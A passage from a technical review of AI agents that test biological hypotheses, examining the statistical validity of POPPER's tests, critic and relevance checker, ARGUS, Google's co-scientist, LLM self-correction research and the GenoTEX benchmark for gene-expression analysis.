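The summariser is nevertheless instructed to answer "False" in this case, even if it would otherwise judge the hypothesis true. The instruction sensibly stops the model from overriding the statistical result, but "False" is the wrong word, and "Not established" would be accurate. In trials with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, POPPER failed to accept about 42% of the true hypotheses about IL-2, and a user would have read that each of them was false.

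The summary of the GRAP2 run has a different fault. It describes the result as a failure to falsify the hypothesis, but POPPER accepted the hypothesis because the evidence against the null passed the threshold. A failure to falsify is weaker support, since tests too small to detect anything would also fail to falsify a hypothesis.

The second test in that run came closest to Popper's idea. The design agent predicted that, if IL-2 production requires GRAP2, no tissue would contain IL-2 RNA without GRAP2 RNA. A single clear exception would count strongly against that claim, although GRAP2 could still regulate IL-2 without being essential. But the execution agent used Fisher's exact test, which checks whether the presence of one RNA is associated with the presence of the other, instead of looking for exceptions. The p-value was 0.18, which is not significant. POPPER's running total of evidence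 for the hypothesis still rose from 2.84 to 3.32, because its conversion formula treats any p-value below 0.25 as mildly favourable.

To refute a claim about regulation, a researcher has to say how large an effect the claim predicts. Suppose the claim is that silencing gene A lowers IL-2 RNA by at least 30%. If an experiment finds a fall of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from a 6% rise to a 10% fall, this is strong evidence against the claim because the interval excludes a fall of 30%. If the experiment instead finds a fall of 20%, with an interval from a 10% rise to a 50% fall, the claim could easily be true. Neither result is statistically significant, and POPPER's summariser could output "False" for both.

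A demonstration in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (Fa and Culjak, 2026) shows how easily people can misread a non-significant result. Fa and Culjak gave two agents the same American health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D had fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no association. Both succeeded using defensible methods. The first agent found that depression scores were 0.045 points lower for every additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D (p = 0.0006), while the second found essentially no difference (p = 0.855). Fa and Culjak present these conclusions as conflicting, but the second result does not refute the first, because its confidence interval, converted to the same units, runs from −0.050 to +0.060 and includes the first agent's estimate. The demonstration is still good evidence that an agent can choose an analysis to suit its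 instructions.

POPPER is named after Karl Popper, but its procedure is closer to the methods of the statistician Ronald Fisher, who wrote in 1935 that experiments exist to give the facts a chance of disproving the null hypothesis. Jin says that the developers follow Popper's view of how scientists test claims, though not necessarily his view of what counts as science. That claim is reasonable when the implication condition holds, because a false hypothesis then has only a small chance of passing. When the condition fails, a false hypothesis may pass easily, and the test is not severe in Popper's sense.

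Fa and Culjak praise POPPER for directing agents to scrutinise hypotheses instead of telling persuasive stories. They mainly criticise it for only reanalysing existing data, and want agents to also design experiments that could distinguish between rival explanations. This is the more important limitation for gene regulation, because the available data largely determine whether a test can satisfy the implication condition.

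### Tests of whether one gene regulates another

The table compares six kinds of evidence a design agent might use for the claim "gene A regulates gene B". All six can give a positive result when the claim is false, but some do so much more easily than others.

| Test | Positive result | How it can happen without regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation across tissues | Levels of A and B rise and fall together | The same type of cell expresses both genes |
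| Tissue specificity | A is most active in tissues that produce B | A has another function in those tissues |
| eQTL | A variant that changes A's expression also changes B's | The variant affects B through another gene, or lies close to one that does |
| Protein interaction | A's protein binds B's protein or a known regulator of B | The binding serves another purpose |
| Rare variants | People with damaged copies of A differ in a trait linked to B | A affects the trait without changing B |
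| Knockout | Disabling A changes B's expression | The guide RNA also hits another gene, or the cells are generally unwell |

Correlation across tissues is among the weakest tests. In the last round of the GRAP2 run, the execution agent compared GRAP2 with 500 randomly chosen genes and found that 5.6% of them were at least as strongly correlated with IL-2. The GTEx table covers 18,639 genes, so around 1,000 would match or exceed GRAP2's correlation, and most of these presumably do not regulate IL-2.

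Tests of tissue specificity have the same weakness. In a run on the gene LCP2, POPPER compared the gene's expression in blood, spleen and a transformed lymphocyte line with that in 51 other tissues and cell lines. The medians were 63.7 and 4.3 TPM, and the p-value was 0.00008. This one result took the total evidence past the threshold. LCP2 does regulate IL-2, so the verdict was correct, but many genes that are active mainly in white blood cells would pass the same test. The lymphocyte line also consists of B cells, whereas IL-2 comes mainly from T cells.

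The design agent's own criticism of this test varied between runs. For LCP2, it accepted the test because a gene that does not regulate IL-2 has no need to be active in immune cells. For RAB39A, it rejected almost the same test because a gene could be active in immune cells for other reasons. The second argument is right, because a gene that has no need to be active in a tissue may still be active there.

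An eQTL test is only useful if it includes gene B. For RAB39A, the design agent proposed testing whether nearby variants affected immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent instead checked whether they affected RAB39A's own expression in neutrophils, and reported a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹³. Almost every gene has such variants, as the GTEx results show, and they provide no evidence about IL-2. A better test would look for variants that change both genes' expression, then check whether the effect on IL-2 passes through RAB39A.

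A test based on protein interactions can also miss real regulation. One protein can control another through a long chain of signals without binding it, and interaction databases are incomplete. POPPER found only three interactions for LCP2, all from one study, and none involved the ten IL-2 genes on its list, so the p-value of 1 is almost no evidence against regulation. LCP2's protein is a scaffold that holds T-cell signalling proteins together, and one of its established partners is the protein encoded by GRAP2.

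Rare inherited variants, like common ones, provide better evidence about cause than an ordinary correlation does. In the LCP2 run, damaging variants were associated with the percentage of lymphocytes among white blood cells (p = 0.00007 before correction for multiple testing, 0.094 after). But a gene can alter the number of lymphocytes by affecting how they develop, without changing how much IL-2 each one makes, so lymphocyte percentage is too indirect a measure to test a claim about IL-2 production.

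Knockouts and other perturbations most directly test a claim that something "regulates" a gene. *Epigenomic insights into CD4+ T-cell–mediated pathogenesis in autoimmune diseases* (2026), a review, argues that for the stretches of DNA that control genes, eQTLs and maps of DNA folding mainly show association or physical proximity, and that researchers need direct perturbation to establish regulation.

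### Confounding by cell composition

Two genes can be perfectly correlated without any regulation between them. Suppose that every T cell expresses gene A at 50 TPM and gene B at 10 TPM, and that no other cell expresses either. Silencing A has no effect on B. If a fraction f of the RNA in a tissue comes from T cells, bulk sequencing gives A = 50f and B = 10f.

| Tissue | T-cell fraction f | A (TPM) | B (TPM) |
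|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 20 | 4 |

B is always one-fifth of A, so the correlation is 1. Only one of the 120 ways to match the five values of B to the five tissues gives a perfect correlation, so a permutation test returns a p-value of 1/120, or about 0.008, even though A does not regulate B.

Real tissue has the same problem. *Cell-Type Heterogeneity in Adipose Tissue Is Associated with Complex Traits* (2019) sorted genes in human fat into 13 groups whose expression varied together, 11 of which correlated with the proportion of some cell type. *Common gene expression signatures in Parkinson's disease* (2020) found that differences in cell composition significantly confounded the expression changes seen in bulk brain tissue from patients. By contrast, *Cell type heterogeneity in gene co-expression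 networks*, a review, cites studies in which the main patterns of correlation were similar across cell types, but notes that one of these studies included only genes with high expression in every cell type. Composition is least likely to affect such genes, which do not include IL-2.

One remedy is to adjust for the T-cell fraction. In the example, dividing each reading by f gives 50 for A and 10 for B in every tissue, so the association disappears. With noisy measurements, analysts usually calculate a partial correlation, which is the correlation that remains after accounting for a third variable:

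r(AB | f) = [r(AB) − r(Af) r(Bf)] / √{[1 − r(Af)²][1 − r(Bf)²]}

If A and B have a correlation of 0.90 with each other and 0.95 with the T-cell fraction, their partial correlation after adjusting for that fraction is −0.03. The result depends on the choice of third variable. In the GRAP2 run, POPPER adjusted for GAPDH, a gene that nearly all cells express, and the correlation with IL-2 went from 0.35 to 0.38. GAPDH is a poor measure of how many T cells a tissue contains, so adjusting for it could not remove the confounding.

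An analyst usually has to estimate the T-cell fraction. *Multi‐omics integration and machine learning identify an ACKR1+ endothelial cell‐based lactate‐immune signature* (2026), a study of diseased arteries, used single-cell data to obtain a typical expression profile for each cell type. It then found the non-negative mixture of these profiles that best matched each bulk sample and calculated partial correlations with the cell-type proportions held constant. As a further check, the researchers pooled single-cell readings from one cell type in each sample and calculated correlations within that cell type. An agent could use either method if it had the necessary tables.

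Both methods preserve a real relationship inside T cells. If A varied from 30 to 70 TPM between the T cells of different tissues, and B was always one-fifth of A, the correlation would remain after adjustment. But this would not show that one gene regulates the other, since activating a T cell changes the expression of many genes at once and could raise both. Adjustment can also hide a real effect. IL-2 makes T cells multiply, so the T-cell fraction may partly result from IL-2 production, and holding it constant may remove some of the effect the test is meant to find.

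Perturbation avoids these problems by changing A directly, as in the earlier experiment with eight dishes of T cells. In the constructed example, silencing A would leave B at 10 TPM, whereas B might fall to 4 TPM if A did regulate it. The silenced and untouched dishes start with the same mixture of cells, so composition cannot explain a difference in B between them.

Suitable data now exist for thousands of genes. *Genome-scale mapping of variant, enhancer and gene function* (2026) used Perturb-seq to target 7,664 genes in human CD4+ T cells, the type that produces most IL-2, and kept about two million cells, with a median of 402 per targeted gene. Targeting one gene changed the expression of another in 96,762 cases, at a false discovery rate of 10%, or about one in 600 of the possible pairs among the 7,300 perturbations and 8,001 genes analyzed. An agent with these results could use a direct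 comparison instead of a correlation across tissues.

Only 79% of the guides in that study significantly reduced the expression of their target, so a negative result from one of the others would be weak evidence against the hypothesis. The result can also depend on the type and state of the cells. *Central control of dynamic gene circuits governs T cell rest and activation* screened resting regulatory T cells and both resting and restimulated effector T cells, and found that regulators of the IL-2 receptor depended on the context. A design agent therefore needs to match the conditions of the experiment to those in the claim.

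### ARGUS

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (Dutta, Obusan and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to DNA variants. More than 90% of the variants that genome-wide studies link to disease lie outside protein-coding DNA, and many may work by changing how strongly a transcription factor, a protein that controls genes, binds to DNA. ARGUS starts with predictions from 458 neural networks, each trained to estimate the binding of one transcription factor. It treats each prediction as a hypothesis and looks for evidence that could contradict it.

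The main source is ADASTRA, a collection of experiments on cells that carry two versions of the same stretch of DNA. If a transcription factor binds one version more often than the other, the variant or something close to it probably affects binding. Both versions are in the same cells, so a difference in cell composition cannot easily explain the result. If ADASTRA is inconclusive, ARGUS checks whether the variant changes a known binding sequence, and then whether it lies in a region with the features of a regulatory element.

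Dutta and colleagues use fixed rules, not a language model, to interpret the results. They chose this design after an early version, based on the small model Qwen 2.5 7B, reported a gain in binding when the estimated probabilities were 0.007 for the original DNA and 0.0009 for the variant. Both figures are negligible, and the change is a decrease. In the current version, a language model writes the report and can optionally choose which source to consult next, but it cannot change a verdict.

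ARGUS handles non-significant results more carefully than POPPER's summariser does. If the prediction was that a variant changes binding, and a well-covered experiment finds no significant difference, ARGUS counts this against the prediction. If coverage was poor, the question stays open. If the prediction was that binding stays the same, a non-significant result is neutral, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. When no direct evidence settles the question, ARGUS usually abstains. The first rule is the weakest, because good coverage does not guarantee that the experiment could have detected a change of the predicted size.

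The published evaluation covers only five hypotheses, and ARGUS abstained on four. One of these concerned the transcription factor KLF6, which the neural network predicted would bind more strongly to a variant associated with cancer. ADASTRA had no data on it, and the binding sequence suggested a change in the opposite direction. The remaining hypothesis concerned FOXA1, which the network predicted was almost certain to bind to both versions of the same DNA. Fifteen experiments showed a preference for one version, at a false discovery rate of 3%, so ARGUS marked the prediction as a probable error. This too rejected a null hypothesis, because the network had predicted no difference. ARGUS has rules for refuting a predicted change in binding, but it did not refute one in any of the five cases.

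## Critic rounds, reviewers and relevance filters

A careful reader can spot some faults in a proposed test before anyone runs it. The test may repeat an earlier one, need data that the tables do not contain, or break the implication condition by being likely to succeed even if the main hypothesis is false. Many systems have a language model review each proposal. POPPER uses two reviewers, first a critic that can revise the proposal and then a relevance checker that can only score and discard it. A review takes far fewer resources than an experiment, but the reviewer is often the same model that wrote the proposal, so it may miss the same faults.

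### Self-Refine

Critic rounds in this form come from *Self-Refine* (2023), by Aman Madaan and colleagues. A single model M writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, with a separate prompt for each job. If x is the task and ‖ means that one text follows another, the first answer is

y₀ = M(p_gen ‖ x).

The model then alternates between giving feedback on its current answer and writing a new one:

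fbₜ = M(p_fb ‖ x ‖ yₜ)

yₜ₊₁ = M(p_refine ‖ x ‖ y₀ ‖ fb₀ ‖ … ‖ yₜ ‖ fbₜ).

The rewriting prompt contains every earlier attempt and criticism, which helps the model avoid repeating mistakes. The cycle ends when the feedback includes no further changes or after a set number of rounds. Self-Refine needs no training, so developers can add it to an existing model just by writing the prompts.

Madaan and colleagues found large gains on tasks such as making a chatbot's replies more engaging, but almost none on mathematical word problems, where GPT-4's accuracy rose from 92.9% to 93.1%. Poor feedback limited the gains in mathematics. ChatGPT, for example, responded to 94% of the solutions by saying that everything looked good. A model can easily identify a dull reply, but it often misses an error in a plausible argument. Checking the implication condition is more like checking mathematics, because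 a test that violates the condition usually comes with a plausible argument that the condition is met.

### POPPER's critic

Huang and colleagues put the whole cycle into the design agent's prompt. After writing a first proposal, the agent has to answer four questions:

- If the main hypothesis is null, is this test also null?
- Does the test duplicate one that POPPER has already run?
- Does it overlap with a proposal that failed?
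- Can the available data answer it?

The prompt emphasizes the first question and includes a warning that a test that fails it is invalid. The agent then considers how to improve the proposal, and can keep it unchanged, revise it or replace it. Any new version goes through another round. In the published runs, the agent writes the proposal, the criticism and the final version in one continuous response, so it is criticizing an argument it has just written.

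The critic does sometimes reject a proposal. In the LCP2 run, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent first proposed checking whether LCP2's protein binds to IL-2 or to other proteins in its pathway. The critic rejected this because one gene can regulate another without their proteins binding. That objection explains why the test might miss real regulation, but the question in the prompt is about a gene that does not regulate IL-2. The relevant objection is that two proteins can bind without either affecting the other's production. The critic raised it only in the next round, when the agent proposed a similar test.

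The agent replaced the binding test with a test for correlation across tissues. The critic approved, arguing that there should be no correlation if LCP2 does not regulate IL-2. This revision probably made the test worse, since many genes active mainly in T cells would pass it.

Huang and colleagues did not report results for POPPER without its critic, so the critic's contribution is unknown. The closest evidence comes from two simpler baselines, one that wrote code to test each hypothesis directly and another that added Self-Refine to criticise the result. On the IL-2 benchmark, adding Self-Refine raised power from 14.0% to 18.3% and the Type I error rate from 2.0% to 10.0%. Both changes are uncertain because results varied between runs, but they give little reason to think that self-criticism alone makes the tests more reliable.

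### The relevance checker

After the critic approves a proposal, POPPER sends the proposal and the main hypothesis to the relevance checker. The checker is a separate call to the model and returns a score with a short justification.

| Score | Label | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Highly relevant | Direct evidence or a clear insight into the mechanism |
| 0.8 | Strongly relevant | Substantial evidence about a major part of the hypothesis |
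| 0.6 | Moderately relevant | Some support, but no direct insight into the mechanism |
| 0.4 | Slightly relevant | Limited evidence from loosely related variables |
| 0.2 | Barely relevant | Very little information and no clear link to the mechanism |
| 0.1 | Irrelevant | No useful evidence |

In the GRAP2 run, tests that scored 0.8 or more went ahead and tests that scored 0.6 did not.

Huang and colleagues introduce the score as an estimate of how strongly H₀, the null of the main hypothesis, implies the null of the proposed test. But the rubric covers strength of evidence, connection to the mechanism and predictive value, and has no criterion for what would happen if the main hypothesis were false. A test of whether gene A is more active in tissues that produce IL-2 could score well because it involves both variables and the expected result fits the hypothesis, even though many unrelated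 genes would give the same result.

The checker reads the description of each test before the test has a p-value, as a relevance filter should, so it cannot select tests because they succeeded.

### Both filters in the GRAP2 run

In the GRAP2 run, OpenAI's o1 made six proposals, all using the same table of gene expression by tissue. The critic accepted every one without changes, and the relevance checker discarded two.

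| Proposed test | Critic | Relevance score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 across tissues | Accepted | 0.8 | 0.031 |
| GRAP2 levels in tissues with high and low IL-2 | Accepted | 0.6 | Not run |
| Whether any tissue has IL-2 RNA without GRAP2 RNA | Accepted | 0.8 | 0.18 |
| Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2 signalling genes | Accepted | 0.6 | Not run |
| Correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2, adjusted for GAPDH | Accepted | 1.0 | 0.028 |
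| GRAP2's correlation with IL-2 compared with that of random genes | Accepted | 0.8 | 0.056 |

The critic accepted the first test on the grounds that if GRAP2 does not regulate IL-2, "we would expect no biology-driven correlation" between them. This is wrong because, even without regulation, the two genes would be correlated if both were active in T cells. The relevance checker acknowledged that correlation does not prove causation but still gave the test a score of 0.8.

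The model later proposed adjusting for GAPDH, and its critic approved because the adjustment would rule out the "trivial possibility" that GRAP2 and IL-2 vary together because of general differences between tissues. That possibility applied equally to the first test, which had already counted as evidence. POPPER has no step for withdrawing a test when a later criticism undermines it. Without the first test, the total evidence from the other three would have been about 7.4, below the threshold of 10, and POPPER would not have accepted the hypothesis at that point.

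The relevance scores are also inconsistent. The checker gave the comparison of tissues with high and low IL-2 a 0.6 because it would show an association and not a mechanism, but the correlation across tissues scored 0.8 with the same limitation. The checker gave the GAPDH test a perfect score and described it as evidence about the mechanism, although adjusting for GAPDH does not account for differences in the number of T cells. Discarding the high-and-low comparison was still sensible because it nearly repeated the first test. The critic had noticed the similarity but decided that the two were not fully redundant.

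### How much the relevance checker helps

Huang and colleagues measured the checker's effect by running POPPER with and without it, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a target Type I error rate of 10%. They used the IL-2 hypotheses, a similar set about interferon-gamma (another immune signalling protein), and DiscoveryBench, a collection of hypotheses from six fields, including biology and economics.

| Benchmark | Type I error without checker | Type I error with checker | Power without checker | Power with checker |
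|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-2 | 34.0% | 8.2% | 89.7% | 58.0% |
| Interferon-gamma | 30.0% | 8.5% | 71.7% | 59.1% |
| DiscoveryBench | 13.4% | 10.3% | 61.0% | 63.8% |

The IL-2 benchmark has 50 false hypotheses and 20 true ones. POPPER accepted an average of 17 false and 18 true hypotheses without the checker, and about 4 false and 12 true with it. This is a worthwhile trade-off if follow-up experiments are expensive. If an agent proposed 1,000 regulators of IL-2 and 100 were correct, then at these rates 77% of the accepted claims would be false without the checker and 56% with it.

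Part of the improvement may simply come from POPPER accepting fewer hypotheses. Requiring more evidence for acceptance would also reduce both error and power. To isolate the checker's contribution, one could raise the evidence threshold for the version without a checker until its error rate fell to 8.2%, then compare the two versions' power.

The experiment has a larger limitation for gene regulation. Huang and colleagues made the false hypotheses by shuffling columns of data, which destroys a correlation between two genes whether it comes from regulation or from T cells. A confounded test therefore behaves like a valid one. The checker must have removed tests of some other kind, perhaps ones based on small p-values within a single column, since those values survive the shuffling. The experiment is good evidence that the checker removes some bad tests, but it cannot show whether the checker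 catches confounding, which the checker missed in the GRAP2 run.

Huang and colleagues also compared the checker with people. Three of the paper's authors scored 90 randomly selected proposals using the same rubric. All three first scored the same 20 proposals, and their agreement was 0.62 by Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. They then discussed their differences and scored ten more, after which agreement was 0.91. Finally, each scored a separate set of 20.

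The checker's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.55 with the human scores, which is moderate agreement on which tests are more relevant. The checker rated about 85% of the proposals as strongly relevant or better, while the human raters rated 77% that highly. Depending on how these ratings overlapped, they could have disagreed on whether a proposal met that threshold in 8% to 38% of cases. The human raters' rubric also does not mention the implication condition, so even perfect agreement would not show that the approved tests were valid.

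### Google's AI co-scientist

Google's AI co-scientist reviews hypotheses instead of statistical tests. In the version that Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, every agent runs on Gemini 2.0. A scientist states a goal in ordinary language, and a Supervisor agent turns it into a plan and assigns work to six other agents:

- The Generation agent searches the literature and simulates debates between experts to produce hypotheses.
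- The Reflection agent reviews them.
- The Ranking agent compares them in pairs and rates them.
- The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses and identifies duplicates.
- The Evolution agent writes new hypotheses by repairing, combining or simplifying the best ones.
- The Meta-review agent finds criticisms that keep recurring, adds them to the other agents' prompts and writes an overview for the scientist.

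The Reflection agent first does a quick review without web access to discard clearly flawed or already known ideas. Those that pass get a full review with a literature search. In a "deep verification" review, the agent breaks a hypothesis into assumptions and then into smaller ones, and judges each on its own. If an assumption is false, the agent decides whether the hypothesis depends on it. In other reviews, it checks whether the hypothesis explains puzzling results in earlier papers, or works through the proposed mechanism step by step to find where it might fail.

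Deep verification would suit POPPER. The claim that two genes can be correlated only if one regulates the other is plainly false on its own, but the error is easy to miss when the claim is part of an argument for a particular test.

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. Each new hypothesis starts at 1200. In the standard formula, the probability that a hypothesis rated R_A beats one rated R_B is

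1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points corresponds to winning about 76% of the time. After each match the winner gains points and the loser drops points, with larger changes when the result is unexpected. The Ranking agent simulates a debate of several turns to decide matches between leading hypotheses, and makes a single comparison for the rest. The Evolution agent's new versions compete against the originals and do not replace them, which protects a good hypothesis from a bad revision.

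Hypotheses' average ratings rose during runs on 203 research goals. The system assigns these ratings itself, so the rise could mean that the hypotheses got better or that they came to match what the Ranking agent rates highly. Gottweis and colleagues therefore also ran the system on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were more often correct, and the top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions. This is useful evidence, but a question with one correct option is much easier to judge than an open hypothesis about a gene.

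The scores from individual reviews predicted correctness only weakly. Gottweis and colleagues measured this by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct idea scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. On GPQA, the reviews had AUCs of 0.63 to 0.65. On a benchmark where the system had to rediscover hypotheses from recent biology papers, full reviews had an AUC of 0.52, or 0.60 with guidance from the Meta-review agent.

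Access to a search engine made a much clearer difference to judgments of novelty. The researchers gave the Reflection agent ideas from papers that were already public, so the ideas should have scored low for novelty. The average score on a ten-point scale was 6.14 without search and 2.38 with it. The agent's scores for correctness also improved, from 7.4 to 8.46, but this is less impressive because a search could find the paper that reported each idea, and a new hypothesis has no such paper. On GPQA, search raised the AUC by only 0.008.

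### Reviewers of finished work

POPPER's critic and relevance checker act before the analysis, but other systems review the results. *The Virtual Biotech* (Zhang, Eckmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a team of agents for drug discovery. A virtual Chief Scientific Officer leads the team and divides each question among specialists in areas such as genetics and clinical data. According to the project's Stanford website, a scientific reviewer then evaluates the methods and claims. If the evidence is incomplete, the reviewer's comments guide further analysis before the Chief Scientific Officer writes the report.

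A reviewer that sees the results can catch faults that a plan doesn't show, such as a sample that turned out to be too small. But if the reviewer asks for another analysis whenever a result is disappointing and accepts any encouraging one, the final p-value will exaggerate the evidence. A pipeline that uses this kind of review needs to record every analysis it ran, including those the reviewer rejected.

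The Virtual Lab, an earlier Stanford system that designed small antibodies called nanobodies against the virus that causes COVID-19, also had a separate reviewer. *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, a commentary on the system, describes a "scientific critic" that examines assumptions and identifies errors while other agents set the agenda or contribute expertise. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, so the critic had the same underlying knowledge as the other agents despite its different role.

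In 2024, Chris Lu and colleagues at Sakana AI and several universities introduced The AI Scientist, which writes complete machine-learning papers and scores them with an automated reviewer. The reviewer, based on GPT-4o, follows the guidelines of a major conference. It lists strengths and weaknesses, gives numerical scores and recommends acceptance or rejection. In the best configuration, the model revised each review over five rounds of reflection, and the system combined five separate reviews.

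Lu and colleagues tested the reviewer on 500 papers submitted to a 2022 conference. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and rejected papers, was 65%, compared with 66% for human reviewers in an earlier experiment at another conference. It accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for the human reviewers. Wrongly accepting a paper is the more important error for a filter meant to save laboratory time. The papers and decisions were also public before GPT-4o's training ended, so the model may have seen some of them. Finally, conferences judge papers on quality and interest, and can accept a paper even if its main claim is false.

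### Can a model correct itself?

Early research suggested that models could not reliably correct their own reasoning. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang, Xinyun Chen and colleagues asked models to review their answers without outside help. GPT-4's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two, because it changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse. The researchers also found that some earlier studies reporting success had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, which a scientist testing a new hypothesis cannot do because the correct answer is not yet known.

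Later results are more favourable to self-correction. Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, inserted errors into the mathematical reasoning of several open-weight models and let them continue. The models often recovered, sometimes by pointing out the error and sometimes by returning to correct reasoning without mentioning it. Even models without special training in long reasoning could do this. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark of correction methods, also found significant gains from self-correction without outside sources, particularly on complex tasks, though methods that consulted outside sources gave steadier improvements.

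These studies refute the general claim that models cannot correct themselves, but they are less relevant to POPPER's critic. An error that a researcher inserts usually conflicts with what the model would have written, so the model has some basis for noticing it. In the GRAP2 case, the mistake was the model's own. If a model reasons that two genes should be uncorrelated when neither regulates the other, it will probably use the same reasoning to approve the test.

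After an error is found, the model still has to use the criticism to correct it. *Feedback Friction* (2025) tested this by giving models several attempts at each problem, with feedback between attempts from another model that had access to the correct answer. Performance improved but levelled off below what the models should have achieved by fully using the feedback. Changing how answers were sampled reduced this shortfall but did not eliminate it. This supports using filters like the relevance checker, which can discard a bad proposal even if the design agent would not have repaired it.

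Whole workflows can still improve on a single answer. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), human experts compared research ideas in pairs. An agent built on DeepSeek V3.2, which generated several candidate directions and selected among them before writing a proposal, scored 177 Elo points above DeepSeek V3.2 alone, equivalent to winning about 73% of direct comparisons. The improvement could come from having more candidates, choosing well among them or presenting the result better, so it does not establish that the model is a good critic. The experts were also judging ideas that nobody had carried out.

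Experiments give the most useful outside feedback in biology, but Fang, Zitnik and colleagues describe this feedback as sparse, delayed and noisy. A critic that works before the analysis has to rely on more readily available sources. It can check whether a table contains a gene, search the literature for other reasons that two genes might be correlated, or look up which cells express them. A search showing that GRAP2 and IL-2 are both active in T cells would have given the critic a specific reason to reject the first test.

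### Using a different model as the critic

A second model can help if it makes different mistakes. Suppose that 20 of 100 proposals break the implication condition and a critic catches 70% of these, leaving six. A second critic that also catches 70% would leave fewer than two on average if its mistakes are independent of the first critic's, but all six if it misses the same ones.

Real models fall between these extremes. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the errors of many models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to have more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Switching to another leading model may therefore remove fewer shared mistakes than a developer would hope.

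Using different models is more clearly useful for avoiding favouritism. In 2024, Arjun Panickssery and colleagues found that models tended to rate their own writing above text that people considered equally good, and that models better at recognising their own work showed this preference more strongly. Gottweis and colleagues partly guarded against this by having two OpenAI models and two Google models compare the co-scientist's output with that of other systems on 15 research goals. All four preferred the co-scientist, so Google's models were not simply favouring a system built on Gemini.

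Judges can agree and still be wrong, though. Human experts ranked the outputs of four systems for 11 of the same goals, with 1 as the best rank. The co-scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would average 2.5. With so few goals, this is weak evidence that experts preferred it.

Separating the critic from the author may help even when the same model does both jobs. Ken Tsui reported in 2025 that 14 models failed to correct errors in their own output an average of 64.5% of the time, although they could correct the same errors when a user supplied them. A developer could therefore send a proposal to the critic in a new conversation, as if someone else had written it, and leave out the author's argument that the test is valid. POPPER already runs its relevance checker in a separate call, but not its critic.

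Repeating the review can also help when a model's criticism is inconsistent, as POPPER's was for the immune-tissue tests of LCP2 and RAB39A. If a critic has a 50% chance of objecting to such a test, three independent reviews have an 87.5% chance of producing at least one objection. However, extra reviews will also reject more tests that are sound. A different model or an outside source is more useful for mistakes the model makes every time, because repetition does not help with those.

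## Running the analysis on real expression data

Once a proposed test passes review, the execution agent runs it. POPPER gives its execution agent prepared tables, but an agent that starts from an archive such as GEO has to build its own.

Some errors stop the program with a message, so the agent can see them and fix the code. Others are more dangerous because the program runs normally and returns a plausible number.

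| Step | Typical error | How it shows in the output |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a dataset | The study does not cover the condition in the claim | A normal-looking result about something else |
| Map gene identifiers | The table lists a gene under an older name | The gene is missing, or the test uses fewer genes |
| Clean the clinical metadata | Patients end up in the wrong group | The effect shrinks, vanishes or changes direction |
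| Normalise | Software that needs raw counts receives rescaled values | A crash, or misleading p-values if the agent forces it to run |
| Handle batches and confounders | Differences between laboratories remain in the data | A long list of "significant" genes |
| Choose a test and check its assumptions | A few outliers or related samples drive the result | A p-value that is far too small, or sometimes too large |
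| Report the p-value | The agent copies the wrong line of a results table | A real number that answers a different question |

### From a public archive to a clean table

*GenoTEX* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that covers most of these steps. Each of its 1,384 problems is to identify the genes associated with a trait, usually while accounting for age, sex or a second disease, using data drawn from 911 GEO and TCGA datasets. To make the answer key, nine bioinformaticians worked through the problems over 20 weeks, following shared guidelines. Two of them analysed each trait independently, and an experienced researcher chose the better version and refined it.

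The same team built GenoAgent as a first system to test. Its LLM agents fill the roles of project manager, data engineer, statistician, code reviewer and domain expert. It did best with OpenAI's o1.

The agent first has to find a dataset that measures gene expression and records the trait. GenoAgent with o1 did this reasonably well, picking the same dataset as the experts in 80.3% of problems. When several datasets are suitable, the guidelines favour the one with the most samples. Choosing the largest dataset makes sense for finding as many associated genes as possible, but for a claim about T cells, a small study of purified T cells may be better than a large study of whole blood.

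Next, the agent has to give every gene a standard name. Older expression data from microarrays, which measure RNA with short DNA probes fixed to a surface, list probe codes instead of genes. A gene can also have several names. For example, CD274, PD-L1 and B7-H1 are all the same gene. GenoTEX provides a dictionary of synonyms from NCBI's gene database, with rules for when two genes share an old name. Without such rules, a lookup could return the wrong gene with no warning.

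The hardest step is turning the submitters' notes into a column that marks patients as 1 and controls as 0. For a breast cancer study, GenoAgent wrote a function that returned 1 if the text contained "breast cancer" and 0 if it contained "lung adenocarcinoma". The diagnosis was in a field about tissue type, which the function misinterpreted. GenoAgent's reviewer rejected the function in one run and approved it in another with identical settings.

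Liu and colleagues score a prepared table against the experts' version by multiplying the overlap in columns, the overlap in samples and the average correlation between the shared values. They measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of shared items divided by the number that appear in either set. GenoAgent with o1 scored 80.6% for gene data but only 32.3% for clinical data.

The finished table, which combines gene-expression and clinical data, scored 79.7%. This score is misleadingly high because an average table has about 18,500 gene columns and only a few clinical ones, so an agent could get nearly all the columns right and still mark the wrong people as patients.

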